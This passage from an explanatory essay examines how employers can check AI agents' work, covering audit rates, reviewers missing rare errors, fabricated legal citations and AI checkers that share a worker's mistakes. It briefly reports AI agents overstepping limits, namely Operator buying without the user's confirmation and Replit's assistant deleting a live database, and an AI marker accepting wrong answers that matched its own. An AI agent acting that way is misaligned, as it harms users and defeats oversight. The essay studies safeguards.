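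Skipping the check can still make sense if errors are rare enough. If a check takes 20 minutes and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, checking everything is worthwhile only when more than one draft in 30 is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* recommends first showing that errors are rare enough, with roughly 3/*q* audits that find no error, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. That means about 90 audits in this example, or 900 if a missed error wasted 6,000 minutes.

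### Why reviewers miss rare errors

As an AI system improves, its remaining errors become harder for a reviewer to find. A reviewer who reads 50 documents a day will come across five errors a day if 10% of the documents contain one, but only one every four working weeks if 0.1% do. At the lower rate, the reviewer gets little practice at spotting errors and little sign of having missed any.

People miss rare targets even when looking for them. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched artificial pictures of luggage for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An employer can insert known errors into the work being reviewed, both to make errors less rare and to measure how many a reviewer catches. However, *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that reviewers may find inserted errors more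 easily than natural ones.

Language models also write wrong answers fluently. Manrique and colleagues found that, in written answers about Colombian law, models whose answers seemed more relevant tended to be less correct. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones, and some did not exist. A reviewer who judges an answer by how well it addresses the question would miss many of these errors. Looking up each citation would find them but take much longer.

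Reviewers can also trust AI too little. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed the economist Alex Moehring about an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists received an AI system's assessments of chest X-rays. The system alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but seeing its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave its assessments too little weight and treated them as independent of their own, although both were based on the same images. When the system was uncertain, seeing its assessments made them less accurate. The system only classified images, so people may respond differently to a language model that explains its answer.

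### Where outside checks stop helping

All of these checks need a way to tell a good result from a bad one. A quick test can show that a program sorts names correctly, but not that a business strategy is sound or that a contract contains every clause the client will need. Testing an easier version of the work is a poor substitute. Manrique and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores predicted well which models would write the best legal answers, but greatly overstated how good those answers would be. The best multiple-choice score was 90.5%, while no model's written answers scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness.

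A check must also happen before any damage is done. Some mistakes in SecondChance could not be repaired once the agent had made them, so a later review could only have reported them. Voting must also come before the action. If three agents each send a payment, instead of proposing one for software to compare, the customer pays three times. Employers therefore have to redesign the work so that agents prepare drafts or change a copy, and nothing takes effect until the check is complete.

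The agent must also be unable to bypass the check. Rabanser and colleagues cite a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without the user's required confirmation. Written instructions also failed to stop Replit's assistant from deleting a live database. A payment system that refuses any order without the customer's code would work more like the interlock on a factory machine, because it does not depend on the agent following instructions.

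Errors that the worker and the checker share are harder to eliminate through design. Suppose the checker shares half of the worker's errors and catches none of those, but catches 90% of the rest. It lets through 55% of all errors, compared with 10% if they shared none. Adding more checkers of the same kind can never bring that below 50%. Kim and colleagues found this problem when they used one model to mark another's answers. The marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

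Hiding the worker's reasoning from the checker, as Sumner did, removes one source of shared error. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study of AI code reviewers in which removing misleading information about a change restored their ability to find faults, while warning them about it did not. But a checker with the same training as the worker may still misunderstand the code in the same way. A check helps more if it uses evidence the worker didn't have. Running a program can reveal a fault that every reviewer overlooked, and counting the boxes in a warehouse can reveal an error in the stock records that rereading them would miss.
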